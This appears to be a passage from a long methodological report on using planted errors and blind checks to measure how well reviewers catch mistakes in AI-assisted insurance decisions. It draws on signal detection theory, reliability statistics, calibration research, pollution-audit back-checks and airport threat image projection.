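In the astrophysics project, GPT-5.6 Sol had a d′ of about 1.83 and a c of about −1.11. Its d′ was slightly lower than that of the insurer's reviewers, although its hit rate was 98% and theirs was 60%. The tasks are too different for this comparison to show which reviewer is better, but it does show how much of a high hit rate can come from readiness to object.

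Comparing c between studies requires checking what each study counts as a "yes". *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same formulas to people who initially disagree with an AI system's advice. It counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. A positive c therefore indicates reluctance to follow the AI in that study, but reluctance to overrule it at the insurer.

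### When d′ breaks down

The formula gives no usable answer if the reviewers catch every error or never raise a false alarm, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. The common remedy is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct approvals). If the reviewers catch all 30 errors and reject three of 60 controls, the adjusted rates are 30.5/31 and 3.5/61, and d′ is 3.72. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) used simulations to compare this method with one that changes only rates of exactly 0 or 1. Adding 0.5 was usually less biased, and on average it always underestimated d′.

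Small samples make d′ as uncertain as the hit rate. With 30 planted errors and 60 controls, the 95% interval around a d′ of 1.90 is roughly 1.2 to 2.6, using a standard approximation.

The theory also assumes that both groups of impressions follow bell curves with the same spread. If they do not, d′ changes when reviewers become more willing to object, even if their ability to spot errors stays the same. Stanislaw and Todorov note that yes-or-no answers cannot test this assumption, but ratings can. The insurer could ask reviewers to mark each decision as clearly correct, probably correct, probably wrong or clearly wrong. Otherwise it should publish H and F next to d′, so that readers can see what reviewers did.

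### Ranking individual reviewers

Finding out which reviewers are best takes far more tests than measuring the team as a whole. Suppose one reviewer catches 70% of errors in the long run and another catches 50%. If each gets five tests a month, the weaker reviewer will match or beat the stronger one in more than a third of months.

Reliability is the share of the differences between reviewers' scores that reflects real differences:

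reliability = real variance/(real variance + chance variance)

Suppose the ten reviewers' true hit rates average 60%, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The variance of the true rates is then 0.1² = 0.01. The chance variance of a score from n tests is about 0.23/n, where 0.23 is the average of p(1 − p) across the reviewers. With five tests each, the reliability is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.046), or 0.18, so more than four-fifths of the variation in monthly scores is due to chance.

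The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how the reliability changes if each reviewer gets k times as many tests:

r₂ = kr₁/(1 + (k − 1)r₁)

Here r₁ is the present reliability and r₂ the new one. Going from five tests to 30 makes k equal to 6, and the reliability rises from 0.18 to 0.57:

| Tests per reviewer | Reliability | Time needed at five tests a month |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.18 | 1 month |
| 30 | 0.57 | 6 months |
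| 92 | 0.80 | 18 months |
| 207 | 0.90 | 41 months |

Ninety-two tests shared among all ten reviewers can measure the team's hit rate to within ten percentage points. Ranking the reviewers with a reliability of 0.80 takes 92 tests for each of them, or 920 in all. Airports that score individual baggage screeners likewise need many test images per person. The formula also assumes that the new tests are as good as the old ones and that the reviewers' relative skill stays the same, which is doubtful over 41 months.

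The insurer does not know the real variance in advance, but it can estimate the reliability from the scores. It can split each reviewer's tests into odd- and even-numbered halves, correlate the two sets of scores and apply the formula with k = 2. If the correlation is 0.40, the reliability of the full score is about 0.57. With only ten reviewers, this estimate is very rough.

The team's score can be accurate even when the reliability is low. If all ten reviewers had a true catch rate of 60%, the reliability would be zero however many tests they took, because there would be no real differences between them. Testing all 45 pairs of reviewers for a difference at the 5% level would still flag about two pairs by chance.

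### Estimating how many real errors escaped

Planted errors can also be used to estimate how many real errors the reviewers missed. This method, called error seeding, comes from software testing. *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy* (Cameron, 2013) describes putting faults into a program without telling the testers and measuring the testing's effectiveness by the share they find.

Suppose that in one month the reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors and 45 real ones. If they catch real errors at the same rate as planted ones, the 45 are 60% of the real total:

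estimated real errors = 45 × 50/30 = 75

An estimated 30 real errors therefore escaped. The insurer must first confirm that the 45 objections were justified, because false alarms would inflate the total.

Chance alone makes this estimate rough. The 95% interval for 30 catches out of 50 is 46% to 72%, so the total number of real errors could be from 62 to 97, and the number that escaped from 17 to 52. These ranges leave out chance variation in the 45 real errors caught, which would widen them.

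A bigger problem is that planted errors may well be easier to catch than real ones. If the reviewers catch only 45% of real errors, the 45 they found came from a total of 100, and 55 escaped rather than the estimated 30. Planting more errors of the same kind would narrow the interval but leave it centred on the wrong number.

Estimating each type of error separately can reduce this problem. Suppose the 50 planted errors were 25 wrong amounts and 25 omissions, and reviewers caught 20 of the wrong amounts and ten of the omissions. The 45 real errors they caught were 25 wrong amounts and 20 omissions. Dividing by the hit rates of 80% and 40% gives about 31 real wrong amounts and 50 real omissions, or 81 errors in total, instead of the 75 estimated from the overall hit rate.

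Litvak suggests a similar calculation for finding out which errors are common in scientific papers. If reviewers catch a tenth of some type of error, one would multiply the number they found by ten to estimate the total. But the method fails for any type that reviewers never catch, because it would require dividing by zero. Litvak therefore expects it will not work yet for AI reviewers, since all of the systems missed the same seven omissions.

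### Using two reviewers instead of planted errors

Capture–recapture estimates the number of missed errors without planting any. Biologists use it to count animals by catching and marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. For the insurer, two reviewers examine the same decisions separately:

estimated real errors = (errors found by the first × errors found by the second)/errors found by both

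Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 errors, the second finds ten, and six appear on both lists. The first reviewer found six of the second reviewer's ten errors, which suggests a hit rate of 60%. The first reviewer's 12 errors would then be 60% of a total of 20. Together they found 16, so about four remain.

This works only if finding an error does not make the other reviewer more or less likely to find it. The condition fails if the second reviewer can see the first one's decision. It can also fail when the two never communicate, because some errors are easy for everyone and others are hard for everyone. Take the earlier example of 100 errors, of which half are easy and half hard. Each reviewer catches 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones:

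| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by each reviewer | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Found by both | 40.5 | 4.5 | 45 |
| Missed by both | 0.5 | 24.5 | 25 |

The formula gives 60 × 60/45 = 80 errors. The two reviewers found 75 different errors between them, so the insurer would think five remained when there were 25. If the insurer could sort the errors by difficulty and apply the formula to each group, it would get the correct totals of 50 and 50.

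The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer concentrates on medical codes and the other on amounts, their lists overlap little and the estimate is inflated. The estimate leaves out errors that neither reviewer can see, perhaps because both lack the customer's full policy. The insurer can plant a few errors in the same set of decisions to find out whether both reviewers miss certain types.

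### Severe errors and different types of error

A hit rate counts a wrong postcode and a wrongly refused operation as one error each. Suppose the 50 planted errors include 40 minor ones that would cost $100 each and ten serious ones that would cost $10,000 each. One team catches 28 minor and two serious errors, and another catches 22 minor and eight serious ones. Both have a hit rate of 60%. But the first team prevents 22% of the possible loss and the second 79%.

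Weighting errors by cost shows this but has two drawbacks. The weights are judgements, so the insurer should set them before seeing the results. The weighted score also depends almost entirely on the ten serious errors, which are too few for a precise result. For two catches out of ten, the 95% interval runs from 6% to 51%. It is better to report the hit rate for serious errors separately and to plant a higher proportion of them than occurs naturally.

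Lijo reports the cost at which a decision would change, which avoids having to choose one. The insurer could do the same for a proposed second review of every decision. At five minutes per decision, this would take 100,000 minutes a month. Suppose it catches 24 of the 40 errors that now escape, which is optimistic because one reviewer has already missed them. The second review would then take about 69 hours for each error it catches, and managers can decide whether catching an average escaped error is worth that much time.

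Hit rates can also differ greatly between types of error. Lijo had an AI model check financial briefs that each contained one wrong figure. When the model could look up between one and nine figures, it caught 89% of the errors that used another company's number, since these left a visible duplicate. It caught 44% to 67% of the other types. The insurer should weight each type in its average by how often it occurs in real work. If it wants a margin of ten points for each of five types, it needs about 460 planted errors rather than 92, which extends testing from two months to nine.

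### How quickly results go out of date

A hit rate measures how well particular reviewers catch the errors of a particular version of the software. When the developer updates the software, its errors change, and the hit rate can fall even if the reviewers are as skilled as before.

In the example with 50 easy and 50 hard errors, the reviewers catch 45 easy and 15 hard ones, or 60%. Suppose an update removes 40 of the easy errors and none of the hard ones. The reviewers now catch nine of the ten remaining easy errors and 15 of the 50 hard ones, which is 24 out of 60, or 40%. The number of escaped errors has fallen from 40 to 36, so customers are slightly better off. But if the insurer still relied on the old rate of 60%, it would infer from the 24 caught errors that only 16 had escaped.

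Reviewers may also check less when the software improves. Lijo models a worker who knows how often the software errs and checks only as long as it saves time overall. In one example, where a missed error adds ten hours of work, the worker misses errors in about 0.85% of drafts at any software error rate high enough to make checking worthwhile. The worker's hit rate is therefore 92% when 10% of drafts are wrong but only 58% when 2% are.

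Nobody has yet tested this model on people, and the AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment usually checked everything or nothing. However, its checking depended on the information it had about the software. Of the drafts Lijo gave it, 30% contained an error. When it had the correct rate, none of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure, but when Lijo told it that only 3% of the drafts were wrong, 22.5% of the briefs did. An announcement that a new version is much more accurate could similarly change how carefully the insurer's reviewers work.

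The insurer should therefore record the software version and the date with every test result. The version name alone may not be enough to identify the software tested. Litvak reports the date of every test run because providers update several of the AI models without renaming them, and the two commercial review tools show no version at all. If the insurer buys its software from another company, the contract could require notice of every change.

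Detecting the effect of an update takes many tests. Suppose the reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors before the update and 24 of 50 after it. The hit rate seems to have fallen by 12 points, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 31 points to a rise of seven. The insurer would need nearly 400 planted errors before the update and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50%. At 50 a month, that would take almost eight months before the update and another eight after it. If the developer releases a new version every quarter, the insurer won't be able to finish this comparison for any of them.

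An organization could plant more errors in the weeks after each software update, concentrating on the parts that changed. Some should be mistakes the new version has made, to test how well reviewers catch them. Others should match the earlier planted errors in type and difficulty. If the hit rate on this second group stays the same while the overall rate falls, the cause is probably a change in the software's errors rather than in the reviewers.

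## Comparing the measured hit rate with the self-report

A measured hit rate of 60% does not contradict a claim that the reviewers "catch nearly everything", because nobody has agreed what "nearly" means. The hypothetical insurer therefore has to turn the claim into a number, and record what that number refers to, before the checks begin.

### Turning a claim into a number

The insurer could ask each reviewer, "Of 100 errors of this type, how many would you catch?" It should illustrate the type with an example, such as a denial that overlooks a policy clause covering the treatment, and repeat the question for other types. A single question about "errors" would hide large differences between types. In *EduPanel*, for instance, the experts checking an AI system's ratings caught 51% of the planted false positives but only 40% of the false negatives. The insurer can ask about a dozen types and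 plant only some of them, so that the questions don't reveal which errors to look out for.

The question should also name the period the checks will cover, because people may otherwise answer from memories of different work. In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) had 151 current and former university students solve logic puzzles and then estimate their own scores. The students averaged 78 out of 100 in the main round but put themselves at 62. The question had asked only about the main round, but McIntosh and colleagues suspect that a harder first round, where the average was 56, influenced the answers.

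Before anyone sees a result, the insurer should store the answers with their dates and settle whether a decision that a reviewer marks "doubtful" but lets through counts as a catch. It should also ask a second question, "Of 1,000 correct decisions, how many would you wrongly reject?", because reviewers could otherwise match their claimed hit rate by objecting to everything.

### Claims about a person, a team or a process

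"I catch 90%", "we catch 90%" and "our process catches 90%" are different claims, and each needs its own test. Testing a claim about one reviewer takes much longer than testing a claim about the team, because only the errors planted in that reviewer's queue count, while the team's test can use everyone's results.

Combining reviewers' ratings of themselves does not give a reliable estimate for the team, because people tend to rate themselves above average. The students in the puzzle experiment placed themselves, on average, ahead of 58% of their peers, when the true average has to be 50%. If every reviewer at the insurer says that she catches 90% of errors but her colleagues catch 75%, the reviewers cannot all be right. Asking reviewers about both themselves and their colleagues is useful because a gap between the answers shows a problem before anyone has planted an error.

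A process can catch more errors than its supervisors do. Suppose the reviewers catch 60 of 100 wrong decisions and a later check on payments catches 20 of the other 40. The company can truthfully say that its process catches 80% of errors, although its reviewers catch only 60%. To test the company's claim, the tester must let the planted errors that reviewers miss go through the payments check, and stop any that remain only after that.

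### Testing a claim of 90%

Suppose the reviewers claimed to catch at least 90% of errors and then caught 18 of 30 planted ones. The calibration gap, which is the claimed hit rate minus the measured one, is 30 percentage points. To find out whether bad luck could explain it, the insurer can assume that the claim is true and calculate how often the reviewers would do this badly. If c is the claimed rate, the chance of x catches or fewer in n tests is

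P = Σ (from i = 0 to x) C(n, i) × cⁱ × (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n errors the reviewers catch. The claim was "at least 90%", so the calculation uses exactly 90%. This value is the most favourable to the reviewers because any higher rate would make a low score even less likely.

| Planted errors caught | Chance of a result this low if the true rate is 90% |
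|---|---|
| 18 of 30 | about 1 in 65,000 |
| 23 of 30 | 2.6% |
| 25 of 30 | 18% |
| 6 of 10 | 1.3% |
| 7 of 10 | 7% |

A common convention is to reject a claim if, were it true, the chance of a result this low would be below 5%. By that standard, 18 catches out of 30 clearly refute a claim of 90%, but seven out of ten do not. Ten tests refute the claim only if the reviewers catch six or fewer, and reviewers with a true rate of 60% have a 38% chance of catching more than that. With 30 tests, their chance of catching too many to refute the claim falls below 2%.

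Passing this test only weakly supports the claim. A team that catches 80% of errors has a 61% chance of catching at least 24 out of 30, which is enough to pass. If the reviewers catch 25, the 95% confidence interval runs from 66% to 93%, so the claim could be true, but the team's actual hit rate could also be much lower. The insurer should then report that the checks did not refute the claim, rather than that they confirmed it.

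To confirm the claim, the insurer has to work out how often a team with a true hit rate of exactly 90% would do as well as the tested team did. Catching 29 out of 29 planted errors, or at least 49 out of 50, would be convincing, because a team at 90% would achieve each result less than 5% of the time. Even a team with a true rate of 95% would catch at least 49 out of 50 only 28% of the time. A convincing result would still apply only to the types of error the tester planted and to the months of the test.

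A failed test can also mislead. Like the confidence interval, the calculation exaggerates the evidence if several reviewers saw the same error. The reviewers might object that the planted errors were harder than the ones they had in mind. An expert who doesn't know the results could settle this by comparing the planted errors with the example in the original question. If the insurer tests many reviewers' claims individually, some true ones will fail by chance. If ten reviewers each really catch 90% of errors and are each tested on 30, there is a 23% chance that at least one will catch 23 or fewer.

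### Asking about every case

To find out whether a reviewer knows which of her checks were poor, the insurer needs her to rate each check, since a single estimate made in January cannot show this. It should ask for the rating on every case, whatever she decides, because she could identify the test cases if the question appeared only on them.

Asking a reviewer how sure she is that her decision is right gives misleading answers when errors are rare. At a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the insurer's reviewers approve 19,741 decisions a month, of which 40 are wrong. A reviewer who is 99.8% sure of each approval is therefore as confident as she should be. But she is equally sure when she approves a planted error, and those approvals are all wrong, so anyone who looked only at the planted errors would call her wildly overconfident.

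A better question is: "Of 100 wrong decisions checked the way you checked this one, how many would you catch?" The answer does not depend on how rare errors are, so the insurer can compare it directly with the hit rate on planted errors. Suppose reviewers may answer only 90 or 70, and their ratings for 50 planted errors look like this:

| Rating | Planted errors | Caught | Missed | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
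| 90 | 30 | 24 | 6 | 80% |
| 70 | 20 | 6 | 14 | 30% |
| All cases | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% |

The average rating was 82, so the calibration gap is 22 points. The reviewers were overconfident at both levels. But they were less sure of the checks that failed. Their ratings averaged 76 for the errors they missed and 86 for those they caught.

The Brier score measures how close the ratings came to what happened. For each planted error, the tester writes the rating as a share (0.9 or 0.7), subtracts 1 if the reviewer caught the error or 0 if she missed it, and squares the result. The Brier score is the average of these squares:

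Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (rating − outcome)²

A score of 0 is perfect. The reviewers' case-by-case ratings in the table score 0.25, which is better than the 0.33 they would have scored by applying their general claim of 90 to every case. But rating every case 60 would have scored 0.24, slightly better still, because the reviewers' general overconfidence cancels out the benefit of what they know about individual cases. If the insurer reads every 90 as 80 and every 70 as 30, the score falls to 0.18. The insurer should confirm this correction on new planted errors, since any correction looks good on the data that produced it.

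### Choosing cases for a second review

The insurer can use ratings like these to choose where to look for errors that its reviewers missed. If missed real errors get low ratings as often as missed planted ones, 28 of the month's 40 will have a rating of 70. If the control cases show that a quarter of correct approvals also get a 70, a second reviewer who reads every approval with that rating will read about 5,000 decisions, including 28 of the 40 missed errors. A random sample of the same size would include about ten. The insurer needs the control cases for this calculation because low ratings are useless for choosing cases if correct approvals get them as often as missed errors do.

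Evidence is mixed on whether real ratings are this informative. In the puzzle experiment, students rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. Strong performers were much more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The weakest performers were less able to tell the difference, and their average confidence on correct answers was only slightly higher than the best performers' average on wrong answers. Ratings may therefore be least useful for the reviewers whose work most needs checking. With the coding agent, Dissanayake and colleagues found that confidence ratings hardly distinguished misses from catches, but thoroughness ratings did distinguish them.

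Studies of medical diagnosis also differ. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* reports that people who examined images of facial skin lesions were more often right when they were more confident, whatever their experience. But in *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, participants' confidence averaged 6.3 out of 10 on a case that only 35% diagnosed correctly, not far below the 7.2 they averaged on a case that 70% got right. A second review limited to low-confidence approvals would miss many confident errors like these, so the insurer should also send some highly rated approvals to the second reviewer at random.

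Reviewers may not ask for help in the right cases if they are left to ask when they feel unsure, though this would be simpler. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, hospital residents (doctors in specialist training) found the cases they got wrong more complex than the ones they got right, and put more effort into them. Yet they wanted to consult another source in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of the cases they got right, a difference not statistically significant. The residents seem to have sensed which cases were difficult but made little use of this when deciding whether to look something up.

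### Why the worst scorers seem the most overconfident

When the insurer compares each reviewer's self-report with her score, the reviewers with the lowest scores will nearly always appear to overestimate themselves most, even if all reviewers misjudge themselves equally.

Suppose all ten reviewers have a true hit rate of 60%, all claim 90%, and each gets five planted errors. A typical month might look like this:

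| Number of reviewers | Caught out of 5 | Apparent gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70 points | 30 points |
| 2 | 2 | 50 points | 30 points |
| 4 | 3 | 30 points | 30 points |
| 2 | 4 | 10 points | 30 points |
| 1 | 5 | −10 points | 30 points |

The reviewers in the top and bottom rows are equally good and equally overconfident, and differ only in luck. The first seems unaware of how bad she is and the second seems modest because the same score is used both to rank them and to calculate the gap. Bad luck lowers the score and so widens the gap. To avoid this, each reviewer's tests can be split in two, with one half used to rank the reviewers and the other to calculate the gap. In this example, the average gap would then be about 30 points for low and high scorers alike.

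Psychologists have argued about this problem for more than 20 years in connection with the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that the least skilled people overestimate themselves most. In a logic test that Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported in 1999, participants in the bottom quarter did better than about 12% of the group on average, but thought they had done better than 68%. Kruger and Dunning argued that people need the same skills to do a task well as to notice that they have done it badly.

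McIntosh and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring skill on 48 puzzles and comparing students' estimates with their performance on another 90, so that no score was used twice. The weaker students still overestimated themselves more, so luck in the scores was not the whole cause. But they were less confident than the stronger students, and they used the information they had about as well when judging their answers. McIntosh and colleagues conclude that people in general are poor at estimating their overall performance, and that their estimates tend towards a common value. If that value is optimistic, it will be furthest from the truth for the weakest students.

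The same thing could happen at the insurer. If three reviewers catch 40%, 60% and 80% of errors and all claim 90%, their gaps are 50, 30 and 10 points, and more tests would not make the gaps equal. The weakest reviewer's claim is the least accurate, but she may be no more deluded than her colleagues, since all three gave the same answer. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) points out that the limits of the scale add to the pattern, because any error in self-assessment must be an overestimate for someone who catches nothing and an underestimate for someone who catches everything.

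Defenders of the original explanation are not persuaded. Replying to his critics in The Psychologist, Dunning cited a 2021 study by Lyons and colleagues in which the people who were worst at telling false news from real news showed little awareness of this and were the most willing to spread false stories. *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* cites two of the original 1999 experiments and a 2008 paper by Ehrlinger and colleagues as evidence that chance in the scores cannot fully explain the pattern. But according to the research blog Replication Index, Kruger and Dunning's 2002 reply dealt only with unreliable test scores and not with the bigger problem, which is that subtracting a score from an estimate builds the pattern into the result.

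McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, also accept that poor performers commonly overestimate themselves more than better performers do. The dispute is mainly about why. The critics' case seems stronger insofar as it rests on an experiment designed to separate the explanations, but its participants were students solving logic puzzles, not supervisors. Either way, the insurer should discount what all its reviewers say about their own effectiveness and should not single out the low scorers for a talk about arrogance.

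Asking reviewers how sure they are of their own estimates may not show which estimates are inflated. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) cites Miller and Geraci's finding that weak students were more overconfident but also less sure of their predictions. But a later study, *Unskilled and unaware*, reports that low performers' certainty about their estimates rose as the estimates got worse.

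### Do checks make reports more truthful?

Blind checks could make reviewers' claims more accurate in two ways. Reviewers could learn from the results how often they miss errors, or they could stop exaggerating because they know someone will compare their claims with a measurement.

Experiments in which doctors were told the correct diagnosis give only modest evidence that seeing results helps people judge their own accuracy. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* compared interns with and without feedback. On easy cases, confidence accounted for 6% of the differences in accuracy without feedback and up to 22% with it. On difficult cases, it accounted for 1% or 2% either way. In *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, telling residents the right answer did not improve their calibration and made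 them less confident about diagnoses they had got right. If errors at the insurer are hard to spot, quarterly results may correct the reviewers' overall estimate without helping them recognise their weak checks.

The best evidence on exaggeration comes from private pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure emissions and report the readings to the state regulator. Because the factories chose and paid the auditors, an auditor who reported too much pollution risked losing the customer. The average fee was around 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a typical plant cost up to about 40,000, which suggests that some auditors did not take all the measurements.

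Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They randomly assigned about half to a reformed system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
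4. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit.

Towards the end, the engineers also back-checked some plants under the old system without telling the auditors in advance. At these plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a pollutant was within the legal limit. Auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit for airborne particles, whereas the back-checks found 59%. False reports of compliance were about 80% less common under the new system. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from choosing more honest firms. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution.

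The experiment cannot show how much of this the back-checks achieved alone, because every plant in the reformed group got the whole package. An auditor might have become more honest because the factory could no longer dismiss him, because the fee now covered the work, or because he feared an unannounced visit. Duflo and colleagues explain that they had too few plants to test each part separately and that some parts would probably not work alone. For example, with back-checks but no random assignment, auditors would still have gained customers by being lenient.

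There are some clues about what each part of the new system contributed. Reported pollution was higher under that system from the start, before auditors' pay depended on accuracy, so the incentive cannot be the full explanation. But reported pollution also jumped when the incentive began in the second year, which suggests that the incentive had an effect too. At plants under the old system, where nobody had expected back-checks, audit firms reported more accurately if one of their audits at such a plant had recently been back-checked. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative because they did not randomise these back-checks for that purpose.

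The auditors also differed from the insurer's reviewers in that they reported on factories, not on their own skill, and many of them were apparently inventing readings. Back-checks can deter people from hiding what they know, but deterrence can't correct a reviewer who sincerely believes that she catches 90%. The back-checks also repeated real measurements instead of planting false ones. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by Rahman that is closer to a blind check, in which an employer secretly changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. They considered back-checks a good substitute because pollution varies on its own.

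If the insurer links rewards to the accuracy of its reviewers' claims, it has to choose the measure carefully. Punishing only claims that are too high would teach reviewers to claim 40% and be safe. The Brier score avoids this. For a reviewer who claims a rate q and really catches a share p, the expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

This is lowest when q equals p, so she does best by stating her true rate. But a reviewer who states a rate of 0 for every check and then misses every error gets a perfect Brier score, so the insurer must also look at the hit rate before rewarding the score.

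The insurer could test how expecting blind checks affects reviewers' honesty. Before asking reviewers for their estimates, it would tell a randomly chosen half that it will compare each estimate with the results of blind checks. The other half would get the same question and the same checks, but no warning. Pay, workload and the choice of cases would stay the same for everyone, so wider reforms could not explain a smaller calibration gap in the warned group. To tell whether a smaller gap came from more honest estimates or better work, the insurer would also compare the two groups' estimates and hit rates separately.

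## What airport baggage screening has learned from blind checks

An airport baggage screener can get more blind tests in five weeks than a reviewer at the invented insurer would get in a year. Most of these tests come from threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Airports also run covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a real or imitation weapon through the checkpoint. Researchers who have both kinds of result for the same screeners can check whether those who catch the planted pictures also catch physical objects.

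### How threat image projection works

The software keeps a library of X-ray images of forbidden items and occasionally merges one into the image of a bag on the screen, at a random position. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual share at 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a forbidden item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it, because the bag may also contain something real. If the software added nothing, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. A message also appears when a screener misses a projected item.

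Screeners know that the system tests them, but not which bags it uses. The test involves no real weapon, so a miss does no harm. It is hard to avoid telling screeners immediately that an image was a test, because staff would otherwise search a passenger's suitcase for a gun that existed only on the screen. But this also helps screeners learn what the tests look like.

The scores affect screeners' jobs. EU rules require extra training for those whose hit rate falls below a set level, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their results.

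### How many images a fair score takes

Buser and colleagues analysed how 728 cabin-baggage screeners at one European airport responded to 1,199,838 projected images from July 2015 to June 2019. The software aimed to add an image to 2.9% of bags, and the average screener saw 345 images in six months.

To measure reliability, the researchers randomly split the screeners' results in half, correlated the halves, and averaged the correlations over 10,000 splits. The Spearman–Brown formula accurately predicted how reliability grew with the number of images, even though the formula was developed for standardised tests and each projected image appeared in a different bag and position.

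The number of images each screener needed to see rose over the four years:

| | Reliability of 0.7 | Reliability of 0.8 | Reliability of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year | 93 | 159 | 357 |
| Fifth half-year | 112 | 191 | 429 |
| Eighth half-year | 189 | 324 | 728 |
| Average of all eight | 125 | 214 | 481 |

During the first five half-years, when the average hit rate was below 90%, about 100 images were enough for a reliability of 0.7. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 adequate for a first impression or for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the individual. In the last half-year, 82% of screeners saw too few images for a reliability of 0.8, and nobody saw enough for 0.9.

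Reliability fell because the average hit rate approached its ceiling. Suppose that screeners' true hit rates average 80%, with a standard deviation of six percentage points. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 then takes about 100 images per screener. If the average rises to 95% and the standard deviation shrinks to two points, luck affects each score less, but the same reliability takes about 275 images because the screeners' true hit rates are so close that even a little luck can change their ranking.

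The rise in hit rates is good news if screeners became more skilled, through experience, training or better recruitment, but not if they only became familiar with the images. Buser and colleagues could not separate these explanations. The airport's two libraries held about 1,000 images each, and it replaced at least 10% of its images each year. At 345 images per half-year, a screener would have seen each image only once or twice in four years, so memory of particular images probably doesn't fully explain the rise. But each object appeared in four images, taken from different angles, and screeners could also have learned what projected items generally look like.

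Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace more images, starting with the easiest, if the average hit rate nears 90%. This makes differences in skill between screeners easier to see, but it means hit rates can't be compared between years. An airport that wants to do both could keep a separate set of images unchanged and show them rarely.

Reliability also doesn't establish whether a particular screener meets a fixed minimum. If a screener catches 80 out of 100 images, the 95% confidence interval for their true hit rate is 71% to 87%. If the minimum were 75%, the airport could not be confident that this screener met it, even if the scores ranked the staff reliably.

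An older study, Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (2005), found much lower reliability for cabin baggage. It compared the hit rates of 333 screeners on even and odd days. After seven months of data, the correlation was only 0.33, which gives an estimated reliability of about 0.50 for the full set of results under the Spearman–Brown formula. Among 74 screeners of checked baggage, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and 0.94 after 16.

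The cabin screeners' hit rates were so high that they varied little. Before the measurement began, these screeners had spent several weeks working with the image library used to score them, whereas the hold-baggage screeners had practised on different images. The hold-baggage library was also harder.

The two systems also built their tests differently. In the cabin system, the software pasted an item into the image of a passenger's bag, so one screener might get a gun in plain view and another the same gun behind a laptop. The hold-baggage system showed complete images of invented bags, in which the item always had the same surroundings. Cabin screeners would notice an invented bag because they can see the real one on the belt. Experts had rated the invented bags for difficulty beforehand. Half of the images contained no bomb, so the system could also measure false alarms.

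### Do high scorers find real weapons?

A reliable score could still measure the wrong thing, such as skill at spotting badly edited pictures. Buser and colleagues therefore compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests at the same airport, in which testers hid guns, knives, bombs and other forbidden items in their baggage. Screeners found the item in 79% of these tests, a lower rate than for projected images.

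Screeners who did better on the images also did better in the covert tests. For each increase of one standard deviation in the image score, the odds of finding the real item rose by a factor of 1.46 according to the study's results table, or 1.48 according to its text. Starting from a hit rate of 79%, a factor of 1.46 implies a hit rate of about 85% for screeners whose image score is one standard deviation higher, and 72% for those one standard deviation lower. The image score therefore separates stronger from weaker screeners, but fairly modestly.

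The difficulty of the covert test mattered much more. The odds of finding the item in the hardest tests were about an eighth of the odds in the easiest. However, the airport's quality staff reassessed each test's difficulty afterwards, when they may have known the result, so they may have rated some tests as hard partly because the screener had failed them.

Each image score combined results from the six months before the covert test and the six months after it, so the scores were not strictly predictions of the test results. A screener who failed a covert test, discussed it with the testers and then became more careful would have a higher score than she had when she failed. This could have weakened the measured link between the scores and the test results.

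A bigger weakness is that both measures counted only hits. The software recorded how many other bags screeners stopped, but only as a total that included many bags that broke a packing rule, such as the limit on liquids. Part of the link between the two scores may therefore reflect screeners' readiness to stop bags rather than their skill. This readiness varies widely. In Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin-baggage study, some screeners hardly ever raised the alarm on a bag without a projected item, while one did so on 19% of them.

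Earlier evidence from the United States was mixed. In *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment*, Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe (2018) mainly tested whether a short tablet test with 72 simulated bags could predict how well airport officers did at work, and found that it could. They also compared officers' scores on projected images with their results on covert tests and, as Buser and colleagues report, found a correlation of 0.31 in one analysis and none in a second set of data. They concluded that the validity of projected images remained unclear.

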